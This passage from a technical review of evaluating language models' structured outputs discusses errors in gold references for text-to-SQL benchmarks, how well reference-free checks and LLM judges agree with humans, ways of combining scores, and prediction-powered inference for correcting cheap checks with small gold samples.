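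The best model's graph score was only 0.116 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors in the gold probably don't fully explain the low score, since most of the gold arrows are right. But the next model scored 0.106, and a gap of 0.01 is too small to rank the two models reliably with gold of this quality.

### Whether harder tasks have worse gold

It would be natural for annotators to make more mistakes on harder tasks, which would make reference-based scores least reliable where they matter most. The audits don't show this. Zhou and colleagues give the number of errors at each of BIRD's difficulty levels, but not the number of tasks they checked at each level. The random sample of 100 by Jin and colleagues gives a rough idea of the mix in the whole set:

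| BIRD's label | Share of a random sample | Share of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 62% | 54% |
| Moderate | 28% | 35% |
| Challenging | 10% | 11% |

Challenging tasks don't have a disproportionate share of the errors, as they should if errors became steadily more common with difficulty. Moderate tasks have somewhat more than their share, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Most of the 166 errors also came from the targeted search rather than a random sample. BIRD's single label doesn't separate structural difficulty from content difficulty, so one could hide a rise in errors associated with the other.

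Comparisons between benchmarks weakly suggest that gold error rates rise with harder tasks or longer queries. Using the same method for both, Zhou and colleagues estimate an error rate of 27 percent for Spider and 37 percent for the harder BIRD, though the margins of error overlap. Spider 2.0-Snow, which has the longest gold queries of the six benchmarks that Jin and colleagues compared, also has a higher error rate than Mini-Dev. But these benchmarks also differ in their makers, data and annotation procedures, any of which could explain the gap.

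Wang and colleagues corrected the gold references for 412 tasks. Even with the new references, their system got only 65.8 percent of these tasks right, compared with 82.1 percent of the others. The questions that misled the annotators may also be hard for models, or some of the corrected answers may still be wrong. To settle the question, an audit would have to check a random sample at each level of difficulty and report structure and content separately.

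### Reference-free tools as auditors

Gold references can still be useful despite these errors. Auditors have published corrected versions of BIRD, and they found many of the errors with tools that need no gold reference. One such tool, SAR-Agent, checks the gold query against the question, the schema and the database, as it would any other output. Human reviewers confirmed 228 of its 274 flags on Mini-Dev (83 percent) and 70 of 79 on Spider 2.0-Snow (89 percent). It cost $0.44 per example on Mini-Dev and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

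These percentages depend on how common faults are. When Zhou and colleagues tested SAR-Agent on their own labelled tasks, it caught 83 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the sound ones. On a set with faults in 53 percent of tasks, those rates give a precision of 83 percent, the same as on Mini-Dev. On a benchmark with faults in 10 percent of tasks, precision would be about 33 percent. Two out of three flags would then be false alarms, and people would spend most of their time confirming that good answers are correct.

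SALUS, the tool by Zhou and colleagues, has four models each write a query for every question. It compares the results and structure of these queries with those of the gold query, checks the question's wording for cues ("how many" usually calls for a count), and learns how reliable each model is on each kind of query. On the random sample of 200 tasks, it found 91 percent of the faulty ones, and 81 percent of its flags were correct. It costs about three cents per task.

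Because such a tool makes known kinds of mistakes, an auditor can correct its total. SALUS flagged 37.2 percent of the revised BIRD set. On hand-checked tasks from that set, it caught 86 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the sound ones. If e is the true error rate, then:

0.372 = 0.86e + 0.09(1 − e)

This gives e = 0.37. The raw rate was almost right because the missed errors and the false alarms nearly cancelled out. On Spider, the same correction lowers the rate from 31 to 27 percent.

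A tool that relies on agreement between models can't detect mistakes that all of them make. SALUS missed three of seven cases in which the database itself was inconsistent, because every model queried the same bad data. If benchmark makers treated the tool's output as final, the gold references could also shift towards whatever current models agree on, and a better model that disagreed with them would lose points. Jin and colleagues avoided this by using SAR-Agent to flag suspicious examples and leaving the final decision to people.

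## How well each kind of score agrees with people

A score may rank outputs differently from the people who have to use them, even when the gold reference is sound. Scores agree with human judgments much less on outputs that models produced than on deliberately damaged structures, and the agreement depends heavily on what the judges could see.

### Ranking tables that models made

Anvekar and colleagues used two sizes of Gemma 3, and InternVL 3.5 with reasoning on and off, to turn texts about finance, health care and sport into tables. Experts ranked the tables by structure, factual accuracy and coverage. The table below gives each score's rank correlation with the experts' rankings and its result on the altered tables of TabReX-Bench.

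| Score | Compares the table with | Altered tables | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabReX | Source text | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-L | Gold table | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| QuestEval | Source text | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| BERTScore | Gold table | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| TabXEval | Gold table | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Exact match | Gold table | 0.46 | −0.01 |

All of these correlations are weak. TabReX's Kendall correlation is 0.30, so it orders about 65 percent of pairs as the experts do (ignoring ties), compared with 50 percent by chance. TabXEval matches the experts on about 59 percent. TabXEval fell from first place on the altered tables to fifth, while ROUGE-L rose from last to second.

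One likely reason for the drop is that real outputs differ less in quality. On the altered tables, a metric could do well just by separating harmless rewrites from large errors. Most of the tables from the four reasonably good models probably have a few mistakes each, so a metric has to rank them by how serious those mistakes are. If this explanation is right, the correlations could fall further with stronger models, whose outputs are even closer in quality.

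The layout of real tables also varies more. An altered table starts as a copy of the gold one and keeps most of its layout. A model that reads about Acme might instead produce one row per office, or a single row with the columns "Leeds staff" and "York staff". Both are correct, but an unexpected layout can disrupt TabXEval's matching of rows and columns and every step after it. Exact match does worst, presumably because almost no cell has exactly the expected wording in the expected place. ROUGE-L may do relatively well because shared words roughly indicate how much of the content a table includes, whatever its layout.

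Raters compared outputs with a gold table where one existed and with the source text otherwise. Their rules for which errors are serious were again close to TabReX's default weights, and some of the paper's annotators were also among its authors. This overlap could account for TabReX's lead over ROUGE-L, which is only 0.06.

A correlation of 0.39 is too low for deciding which of two tables to keep. It may be enough for comparing two models over thousands of tables, because random errors in the score average out. Systematic errors remain however many tables are scored, so a metric that scores a particular layout too low would underrate a model that usually produces that layout.

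### Chart assistants with and without references

Comparing reference-based and reference-free scores is fairer when both are versions of the same metric. In *LEXARA-RF*, Palani and Setlur (2026) wrote a reference-free version of each of their 13 existing reference-based metrics for assistants that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation. The chart is a structured output because the model writes a formal specification that a program draws.

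Eight of the metrics concern the chart. Data Fidelity, for example, reruns the chart's calculations on the original data and compares the results. Filter Accuracy identifies the conditions the user asked for and checks for them in the specification. The other five metrics concern the explanation, and some of these rely on an LLM judge.

In one example, a user asks for the top ten customers by profit in 2023 and the assistant ranks them by sales. Field Similarity drops to 50 percent and Sort Accuracy to 70 percent, which points to the mistake. But the other chart metrics score 92 or 100 percent, so the chart's average is 89 percent. A team that looked only at the average would accept a chart that ranks customers by the wrong measure.

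Two trained experts rated 120 answers from 0 to 100 on each dimension. The median rank correlation between the reference-free metrics and the experts was 0.60. Correlations were between 0.68 and 0.74 for metrics that recompute something, such as Data Fidelity and Filter Accuracy, but only 0.42 to 0.52 for the judge's ratings of insight and coherence. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which compare the explanation with a reference text, had correlations of 0.18 and 0.24.

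The two studies differ in design, so the 0.60 correlation doesn't show that charts are easier to score than tables. Palani and Setlur chose the 120 answers to cover a wide range of metric scores, which tends to raise correlations. Their experts also rated the same narrow qualities that the metrics measure, whereas Anvekar and colleagues asked for one overall ranking.

On 11 of the 13 dimensions, the test found no significant difference between the reference-free and reference-based versions in how well they agreed with the experts. Either there was no difference or the sample was too small to detect it. Palani and Setlur calculate that they would need about 400 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in correlation, such as 0.65 for the reference-based version of a metric and 0.60 for the reference-free one. With the study's 120 answers, that chance is about a third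 at best.

To show that two metrics are equally good in practice, a researcher has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 0.05, and show that the whole margin of error lies within it. Palani and Setlur accept this and claim only that the versions were indistinguishable at this sample size. On the two dimensions where the test did find a difference, it averaged 0.04. A gap that small can still be statistically significant if the two versions' scores for each answer are nearly the same.

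Equal agreement with experts also doesn't mean that two metrics agree with each other. In 36 of the 120 cases, the two versions differed by more than 15 points on a scale of 100. Two annotators examined these and sorted them into three groups:

| What the annotators found | Share of the 36 cases |
|---|---|
| The answer was a valid alternative to the reference | 44% |
| The explanation disclosed an assumption in other words | 32% |
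| A real error by the metric | 24% |

The shares must be approximate, since 32 and 24 percent of 36 aren't whole numbers. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the reference seems to be at fault because it covered only one good chart or one way of wording an assumption. Such false rejections are expected in theory when a task has many right answers. But the annotators looked only at large disagreements, so the 36 cases would not include an answer that both versions misjudged in the same way.

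### Diagrams and flowcharts

*DiagramEval* (Liang and You, 2025) scores diagrams that models draw for research papers. It treats each piece of text in a diagram as a node and each arrow as an edge, and uses a small language model to identify the arrows. Node F1 measures how many nodes match those of a reference graph. Path F1 measures whether a path of arrows leads from one matched node to another in both graphs. The reference graph can come from the research paper's text or its original diagram, so the method can work with or without a gold diagram.

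To test the scores against human judgement, two researchers rated whether each of 50 diagrams by Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed the same logic as the original diagram. Nearly half of the ratings were zero. Node F1 correlated with the ratings at 0.43 and Path F1 at 0.41. With only 50 diagrams, the rough 95 percent interval for Node F1 runs from 0.17 to 0.63, which is too wide to tell which of the two is better. CLIPScore, which uses a general vision model to compare a picture with a caption or another picture, did much worse, at 0.11 and 0.08. One diagram that contained all the expected text but showed no clear flow got full marks from CLIPScore and zero from Path F1.

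These numbers don't support the version that uses the paper's text. The question the researchers answered also favoured resemblance to the original, so a clear diagram that explained the method differently could get a low rating from both them and the metric, which would raise the correlation.

Path F1 can also penalize a shortcut it was meant to allow. Liang and You compare paths instead of single arrows so that a model can skip a minor step and draw A → C where the original has A → B → C. But their published formula removes unmatched nodes before it looks for paths. Removing B leaves the original with no path from A to C, so the model's arrow counts as an error.

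Nguyen, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation*, work on the reverse task, turning a picture of a flowchart into Mermaid code. They designed their checks for firms that process new scans and whiteboard photographs, for which no reference code exists. They estimate recall by using a text reader to extract the words in the picture and counting how many appear in the code. They estimate precision by having a separate model look at the picture and answer yes or no to whether each box and arrow in the code appears there.

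The test used 197 flowcharts that had gold code, with outputs from four models. The estimates correlated with the gold-based scores at 0.97 for recall, 0.91 for precision and 0.94 for F1, and the estimated F1 was off by about one point on average. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of their ranks. No people judged the outputs, so the 0.94 can't be compared with TabReX's 0.39. The test does show that a reference-free check can closely reproduce a reference-based score when the picture contains the whole answer.

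The result depends heavily on the checking models. Using a weaker text reader, PaddleOCR, lowered the correlation for recall from 0.97 to 0.32. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered the correlation for precision from 0.91 to about 0.35, even though the older model's yes-or-no answers were nearly as accurate (an F1 of 0.96 compared with 0.98). This is probably because most of the code was almost right, so a few mistakes by the checker were as large as the real differences between outputs. A team using such a check therefore has to revalidate it whenever it changes the checking model.

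The method also can't detect a missing arrow unless the arrow has a label. Code with every box and no arrows could get full marks, although nobody could follow the process it describes.

### Judges on easy and hard requirements

A judge's accuracy on ordinary items may be a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult ones. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases in which a judge has to decide whether a model's response meets one requirement. The judge sees the instruction, the response and the requirement, but no gold answer. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that the response meets and on those it doesn't, so guessing gives 50 percent.

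| Judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

Many benchmarks have used GPT-4o as their judge, but it did little better than chance on the hard items. It was only five points behind the best judge on the easy items, so a validation study that used only those would have missed most of the difference between the two judges.

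"Hard" here means difficult to judge, not that the task itself was difficult. Pan and colleagues first had four judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each response's whole checklist at once. They discarded every requirement on which all four agreed and had the judges grade the rest one at a time. Items on which the judges now agreed were labelled easy. For the others, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' arguments, and the item was labelled hard if those two reached the same verdict. Since even the easy items were disputed at first, judges are probably more accurate in everyday use than either column suggests. On every hard item, at least one of the four original judges had been wrong, which lowers the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, since it was one of them.

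The method favours o3 because its own verdicts helped decide the labels, but its balanced accuracy was only 85 percent when it judged the hard items again. People agreed with the labels on 85 percent of a sample of 160 items, so a judge that always agreed with people would score only about 85 percent. The best judges are already near that limit, so the benchmark can't show whether newer ones are better.

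Most of the responses are free text. The items about format are the closest to structured output. GPT-4o was right on 67 percent of these, compared with 71 percent overall, while o3-mini was right on 85 percent, compared with 81 percent overall. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with rules, as a schema validator does, instead of with a judge.

The way a judge works through a checklist also affects the result. Three judges graded the same responses from a small Qwen model. When each judge graded the whole checklist at once without giving reasons, the share of requirements marked as met ranged from 55 percent (GPT-5.1) to 80 percent (GPT-4o). When the judges graded one requirement at a time and gave reasons, the range narrowed to between 62 and 74 percent. The choice of judge can therefore change a benchmark score by more than most competing models differ from each other.

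### The same judge with and without a gold answer

Running a judge with and without a reference, and changing nothing else, directly tests what the reference adds. The main experiments of this kind use free text, so they give only indirect evidence about structured outputs.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with full answers, which took about an hour each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, after finding that 15 of its 40 model-written references were wrong or badly reasoned. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as right or wrong, counting a response as wrong if any part of it was wrong, as one would for a database record.

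The figures below are values of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They cover the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, so that its answers could also serve as references. The columns separate questions the judge could answer from those it couldn't.

| Reference given to the judge | Judge could answer | Judge couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
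| Expert's answer | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's answer, checked by people | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Without a reference, the judges agreed moderately well with experts on questions the judges could answer themselves and poorly on the rest. Giving them an expert's answer improved agreement on both kinds of question, by about twice as much on those they couldn't answer. Agreement on those questions was still lower, possibly because a judge that can't solve a problem also has trouble following the solution.

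A reference written by the judge itself is no substitute for an expert's. On questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer, its agreement with experts when choosing between two responses fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. But a model-written answer that people had checked was almost as good as an expert's, with overlapping margins of error. A reference apparently works well as long as somebody has verified it, regardless of who wrote it. With an expert's answer, even the small model Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

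The experts had the same reference answers when they marked the responses. This favors judges that also had the references, though probably only slightly, because the questions were meant to have only one right answer.

The last row of the table shows that, for questions the judge could answer, a wrong gold reference lowered agreement from 0.56 to 0.22, so giving the judge no reference would have been much better. The judges must have departed from the wrong reference some of the time, because following it faithfully would have meant rejecting nearly every response, and kappa would have been about 0. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) finds the same behaviour in question answering. When researchers replaced the gold answer with one that conflicted with the judge's own knowledge, judges often failed to grade by it. This protects some correct outputs from a faulty reference, but it is a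 problem if the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example when a company has just changed its chief executive.

A judge can also do well with the source material instead of a gold answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which also concerns free text, reports that a judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5 percent with neither, 85.2 percent with the source material and 91.9 percent with the gold answer. The source material provided about three-quarters of the improvement that the gold answer did. Part of the gold answer's remaining advantage arises because a correct answer repeats it, which leaves the judge little to decide.

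The paper concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it gives one of many acceptable answers. The evidence for harm is weaker. On 310 summaries, a judge given a reference summary flagged more of the correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. The result is consistent with the chart study, where most of the large disagreements came from valid answers that the reference didn't cover.

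For work closer to structured output, the best evidence is *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks that include building financial models. Giving the judge a rubric raised its correlation with expert grades from 0.20 to 0.63. A rubric is at most a partial reference, and the comparison is biased in the rubric's favor because the experts graded with the same rubric and someone without financial expertise wrote the judge's no-rubric prompt.

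None of these experiments gives a judge a JSON record and splits the results by whether the judge could have extracted the values itself. If the pattern carries over to JSON records, a judge without a gold answer should be fairly reliable on the Acme sentence, which any current model can read correctly. It should be much less reliable on the recorded meetings, where the best model in the Structured Output Benchmark matched fewer than a quarter of the gold values. A judge can look up each value of a record in the source, which is often easier than finding all the values from scratch, but nobody has yet measured how much this helps.

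## Combining the two kinds of score at different levels of difficulty

An evaluator who has both kinds of score can merge them into one number for each output, or use a few comparisons with gold references to correct the result of many reference-free checks.

### Gates

A gate gives an output no credit for its content unless it passes a check of its form. Singh and colleagues use one in the Structured Output Benchmark:

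gated value accuracy = raw value accuracy × h × coverage gate

Here h is 1 if the output parses, has an object or a list at the top and satisfies the schema, and 0 otherwise. The coverage gate depends on F, the F1 between the paths in the output and the paths in the gold answer. For text, it is 1 if F is at least 0.95 and 0 if not. For document pages and meetings, it is (F/0.90)², with a maximum of 1. This is what happens to four versions of the Acme record:

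| Output | Raw value accuracy | Gated, text | Gated, pages and meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate B (staff numbers swapped) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Candidate C (year in quotation marks) | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| York missing | 0.67 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Hull invented | 1.00 | 0 | 0.91 |

The zero for candidate C makes sense if the program that reads the record would crash. The last row shows a benefit of the coverage gate, since value accuracy is measured only on gold values and on its own does not penalize an invented office.

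The text gate is harsh on small records. If a record has ten or fewer values, missing one lowers F below 0.95, and the model gets no credit. Singh and colleagues fixed both thresholds in advance and didn't test others. Because the gate for text is stricter, the gates probably make the drop in accuracy from text to meetings look smaller than it is.

A gate works well for faults that make the output useless even if its values are correct. It works less well for repairable faults, such as the trailing commas that spoiled many of Contextual AI's financial reports. A gated average also doesn't show why a score is low. A model that scores 0.40 may return valid records half the time and get 80 percent of their values right, or it may always return valid records and get 40 percent of the values right. Publishing the validity rate next to the gated score lets readers distinguish the two cases.

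### Weighted sums

In StructEval, Jiang and colleagues add the parts instead of multiplying them:

text formats: score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords  
visual formats: score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.1 × keywords + 0.7 × picture questions

The keywords are path rules for text formats and expected words for visual ones. An empty pair of braces gets 0.2 because it parses, even though it meets none of the requirements. A web page that renders as a blank screen gets 0.3 if its code contains all the expected words.

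In a sum, strength in one part makes up for weakness in another. Suppose one model's output always parses and meets 70 percent of the rules. Another model's output parses 90 percent of the time and, when it parses, meets 80 percent of the rules. Both score 0.76. A firm would prefer the second model if it can retry failed outputs, but might prefer the first if it can't.

When nearly every output parses, the syntax term adds 0.2 to every score and makes the gap between easy and hard tasks look smaller. A model that meets 90 percent of the rules on easy tasks and 30 percent on hard ones would score 0.92 and 0.44, a gap of 48 points instead of 60.

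The overall score of the Structured Output Benchmark uses both methods: it gates some of seven measures, then averages all seven. By its formulas, candidate B gets 0.76, candidate A gets 0.67 and candidate C gets at most 0.12. A is the correct candidate but scores below B because the benchmark compares lists by position, a fault that combining scores can't correct.

### Averages of several metrics

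Averaging many metrics might seem safer than relying on one. Anvekar and colleagues tried this on TabReX-Bench, their set of deliberately altered tables, with three groups of metrics. The figures are rank correlations with the human order:

| Metrics in the group | Best member alone | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five measures of word or embedding similarity | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
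| P-Score and H-Score | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| TabXEval and QuestEval | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.54 |

The best average reached 0.56, compared with 0.75 for TabReX alone, and none of the averages beat the best metric in its own group.

The last row is the strangest, because QuestEval alone has a correlation of 0.63, so both averages did worse than either part. Redundancy can't explain this. If two scores are on the same scale and have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the human order and c with each other, their average has a correlation of:

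(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + c))

Even if the two scores were duplicates (c = 1), this would give about 0.72. The result was probably 0.32 because the raw scores had different ranges or pointed in different directions, so that one dominated or cancelled the other. Evaluators should therefore convert metrics to ranks or a common scale before averaging them.

According to the formula, averaging these two metrics would beat TabXEval's 0.80 only if c were below about 0.6, meaning the two made fairly different mistakes.

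### What one average over all levels hides

Singh and colleagues also combine results across tasks. They weight each record 1, 2 or 3 for an easy, medium or hard schema, because complex schemas are common in production. But the benchmark has no easy records, so only the weights 2 and 3 apply. Weighting therefore raises the share of hard schemas in the text average only from 61 to 70 percent.

The weights also depend on a record's schema, not its content. A meeting record with a list of objects counts as much as a Wikipedia record with one, although models get far fewer of the meeting record's values right. Since there are 5,000 text records and only 115 meetings, the meetings have about 2.5 percent of the total weight. If a model's value accuracy on meetings rose from 20 to 80 percent, its overall value accuracy would rise by only 1.5 points.

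Giving the three sources equal weight changes the order of the models:

| Model | Text | Document pages | Meetings | Published average | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.830 | 0.575 | 0.219 | 0.804 | 0.541 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.798 | 0.672 | 0.178 | 0.778 | 0.549 |

Gemma-4-31B ranks tenth for value accuracy in the published average but first with equal weights. Neither ranking is the correct one, and the gap of 0.008 is small for test sets of 209 and 115 records. A firm that processes scanned pages needs the column for pages rather than any average.

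It is better to report structural and content difficulty separately. For each combination (say, deep schema and simple values), a benchmark can give the number of records, the share that pass the structural check and the share that match the gold answer. A falling pass rate suggests structural errors. If the pass rate stays high while the match rate falls, the more likely cause is wrong values or an overly strict comparison.

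### Correcting a cheap check with a gold sample

The methods so far need a gold answer for every output they score. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a method that needs gold answers for only a small sample. They present it as a tool for science, where measurements are harder to obtain than a model's predictions, and trace the formula for averages to the difference estimator from survey sampling.

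Suppose a firm has N outputs with only a check score, and n others with both a check score and a gold score. Then:

estimate = mean check score on the N outputs + mean (gold score − check score) on the n outputs

The first term, the share of all outputs that pass the check, is precise but may be wrong because the check makes mistakes. The second term uses the gold sample to measure that error. If 70 percent of 5,000 outputs pass, and 20 of the 200 outputs in the gold sample pass although they are wrong, the estimate is 0.70 − 20/200 = 0.60.

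The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate:

standard error = √(variance of (gold − check) / n + variance of check / N)

A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Since N is large, the width depends mostly on how much the difference between gold and check varies across outputs.

This example has an easy and a hard level, each with n = 200 and N = 5,000, and a check that passes every correct output. On the easy level, 60 percent of outputs are correct and 70 percent pass, so the difference is −1 for the 10 percent that pass but are wrong, and 0 for the rest. The variance of the difference is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the variance of the check is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is therefore √(0.09/200 + 0.21/5,000) = 0.022, compared with √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035 using the 200 gold scores alone.

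| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 30% |
| Pass the check | 70% | 98% |
| Pass but are wrong | 10% | 68% |
| Standard error, gold sample alone | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Standard error, corrected check | 0.022 | 0.033 |

On the hard level, the correction makes the estimate slightly noisier, because a check that passes 98 percent of outputs gives almost no information about which ones are right. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) avoids this with a weight λ that multiplies the check score wherever it appears in the estimate. The estimate uses only the gold sample when λ = 0 and is the formula above when λ = 1. The best λ is about 0.82 on the easy level, which gives a standard error of 0.021, and about 0.29 on the hard level, which gives 0.032.

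How many gold scores does a check save? According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share is roughly the squared correlation between check and gold. For a check that passes every right output, with a as the share that are right and q as the share that pass, this works out as:

share saved ≈ a(1 − q) / ((1 − a)q)

The result is 64 percent on the easy level and less than 1 percent on the hard one. The check only needs to correlate with the truth, so it can be biased or even poor by ordinary standards. But the saving disappears as q approaches 1.

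Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on comparisons of translation systems. With an LLM judge's scores alone, the 95 percent intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it nearly 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

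When comparing two systems, the number of gold labels saved depends on how well the check predicts the *difference* between their outputs on the same input. A validator that passes every output from both models always gives a difference of zero, so it saves no labels even if one model is much better. Gao and colleagues also found that scoring the two systems on different inputs usually raises the variance of the corrected estimates, by an average of 11 to 167 percent depending on the dataset. An evaluator who can label outputs for 200 records should therefore run both models on all 200.

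### Where the gold labels should go

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) divide the outputs into groups, correct the check separately in each, and average the results, weighting each group by its share of the outputs. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, the overall estimate here is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. Each group has its own λ, so a check can have a large influence on the estimate for easy tasks and almost none on the estimate for hard ones.

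They also work out how to divide a fixed number of gold labels (outputs with a gold score). For the most precise overall average, the number in each group should be proportional to:

group's share of outputs × standard deviation of (gold − λ × check)

Here are several ways to divide 400 labels between the two levels, with λ = 1 in the second row:

| Aim or rule | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall average, no check | 207 | 193 |
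| Best overall average, corrected check | 157 | 243 |
| Equal precision on both levels | 125 | 275 |
| Trust the check's own pass rates | 306 | 94 |

Without a check, the easy and hard levels need about the same number of labels. When a check is available, more of the labels should go to the hard level, where passing the check is a less reliable sign that an output is correct. This barely improves the estimate of the overall average, whose standard error falls from 0.0199 with an even split to 0.0195. The better reason to move labels is to learn more about the hard level itself, which would need about 430 labels to reach the standard error of 0.022 that the easy level reaches with 200.

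Nobody knows the standard deviation of the difference before collecting gold labels, so Fisch and colleagues estimate it from the judge's confidence. On summaries, 300 human ratings gave about as much precision as 600 would have without their method, and the intervals remain valid even if the confidence is misleading. But in the last row, a check that passes 98 percent of outputs looks almost certain, and a rule that trusts that apparent certainty sends most of the labels to the wrong level.

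Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, which compares ways of dividing labels for 19 question-answering systems, whose answers had to be supported by a cited source. Dividing the labels according to the automatic score's confidence lowered the squared error for 13 systems, by as much as half, but raised it by 72 percent for one. In that system's highest-scoring tenth of answers, the scores were nearly 1, but only 77 percent of the answers were supported. This method had cut that group's labels from 25 to 5.

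They recommend starting with a simpler method, which is to group the outputs by automatic score, sample the same proportion from each group, and average the human scores, weighting by group size. With ten groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only a further 1 to 5 percent, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the automatic scores.

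The same thing happens with a pass/fail check. On the easy level, labeling 140 passes and 60 fails gives a standard error of 0.021, the same as the correction with the best λ. If the check never rejects a right output, the 60 labels on fails add no information, and labeling 200 passes instead lowers the error to 0.018. A careful evaluator would still label some fails, since a validator that rejects candidate C may be rejecting records the firm could use. On the hard level there are hardly any fails to skip, so the error stays at 0.032.

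Another option is to spend part of the budget on a pilot and use its results to decide where the remaining labels go. In the same study, this did worse for all 19 systems than dividing the labels by the automatic scores alone. Averaging the two divisions did better for 17 of them, but the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time. On the study's other data, where people chose between two responses, the averaged division helped in only one of eight cases.

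A more precise score for each system doesn't guarantee a better choice between systems. With 250 labels per system, confidence-based division picked the best of the 19 systems in 97.2 percent of trials, compared with 99.1 percent for equal proportions. All these experiments used translations, summaries, answers and other free text. The formulas also apply to JSON records, but the savings may be larger or smaller.

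### What the correction assumes

The gold sample must be random within each level. If a firm has gold records only for invoices that customers complained about, the model will look worse than it is. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that when the chance of having a label depends on the unseen result, every method they tried was biased, including using gold labels alone. The N outputs must also come from the same mix of tasks as the n in the gold sample. A correction measured on last year's invoices may be wrong for a new supplier's layout.

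The gold scores must be correct, because the method treats any difference between the gold score and the check as an error in the check. Suppose a strict comparison rejects one in ten correct outputs on the easy level. The estimate would settle around 0.54 instead of 0.60, and a 95 percent interval from 200 labels would contain the true value only about 39 percent of the time. A larger sample would make this worse, because the interval would narrow around the wrong value. With error rates like those in BIRD, verifying 200 gold answers may be a better use of money than collecting 400 unverified ones.

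The evaluator must also finalize the check before looking at the gold sample. Song and colleagues found that reusing a prediction model's training data for the correction made the intervals too narrow. An evaluator who adjusts a judge's prompt until the judge agrees with 200 gold records therefore needs new gold records to measure the judge's errors.

Finally, the intervals rely on approximations that need a reasonable number of independent cases. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* reports noticeable departures from these approximations with fewer than 20 labels. Gao and colleagues found that the standard test could report false differences too often in small samples. They suggest a permutation test, which compares the observed result with results recalculated after randomly reversing the signs of the differences many times. Counting fields can overstate the number of independent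 cases, because fields in the same record tend to go wrong together. For example, 200 fields from ten invoices contain less information than 200 fields from 200 invoices.

### Choosing cases for human review

The correction estimates how many outputs are right but doesn't identify them. Where an evaluator has both scores for the same outputs, their disagreements show where to look:

| | Matches the gold answer | Differs from the gold answer |
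|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | Probably right | Wrong value that the check missed, harmless difference, or faulty gold |
| Fails the check | False alarm, or a mistake that the gold answer shares | Probably wrong |

Singh and colleagues publish examples from the top right cell, all valid records that failed exact comparison. One model gave a musician's occupation as "American country music artist", although the source didn't mention "American". Another described a rating scale as "Scale of one to seven", while the gold answer also explained what 1 and 7 meant. Singh and colleagues count the first as a real error and the second as mainly a difference in wording, with some loss of information. A person has to make such decisions, which may depend on what the record is for.

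On hard tasks, schema validity is a poor check to pair with gold comparison when choosing which outputs to review. With the figures above, and a gold comparison that makes no mistakes, the two would disagree on 100 of every 1,000 easy outputs and 680 of every 1,000 hard ones. Reviewers would have to read nearly all the wrong outputs. A source-grounded check can reject wrong values too, so it should leave a shorter list. That list should be more useful because many of the remaining disagreements may come from faults in the reference, as in Palani and Setlur's chart study.

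Reviewing only outputs that differ from gold can also bias the results, because corrections can then raise a model's score but never lower it. Checking a small random sample of the outputs that match gold would show how often the model and the gold answer share a mistake.

Cases chosen for disagreement also can't serve as the random gold sample. On the easy level, every disagreement is a wrong output that passed the check, so the gold score minus the check score would average −1 in such a sample. The corrected accuracy would then be 0.70 − 1, or −30 percent.
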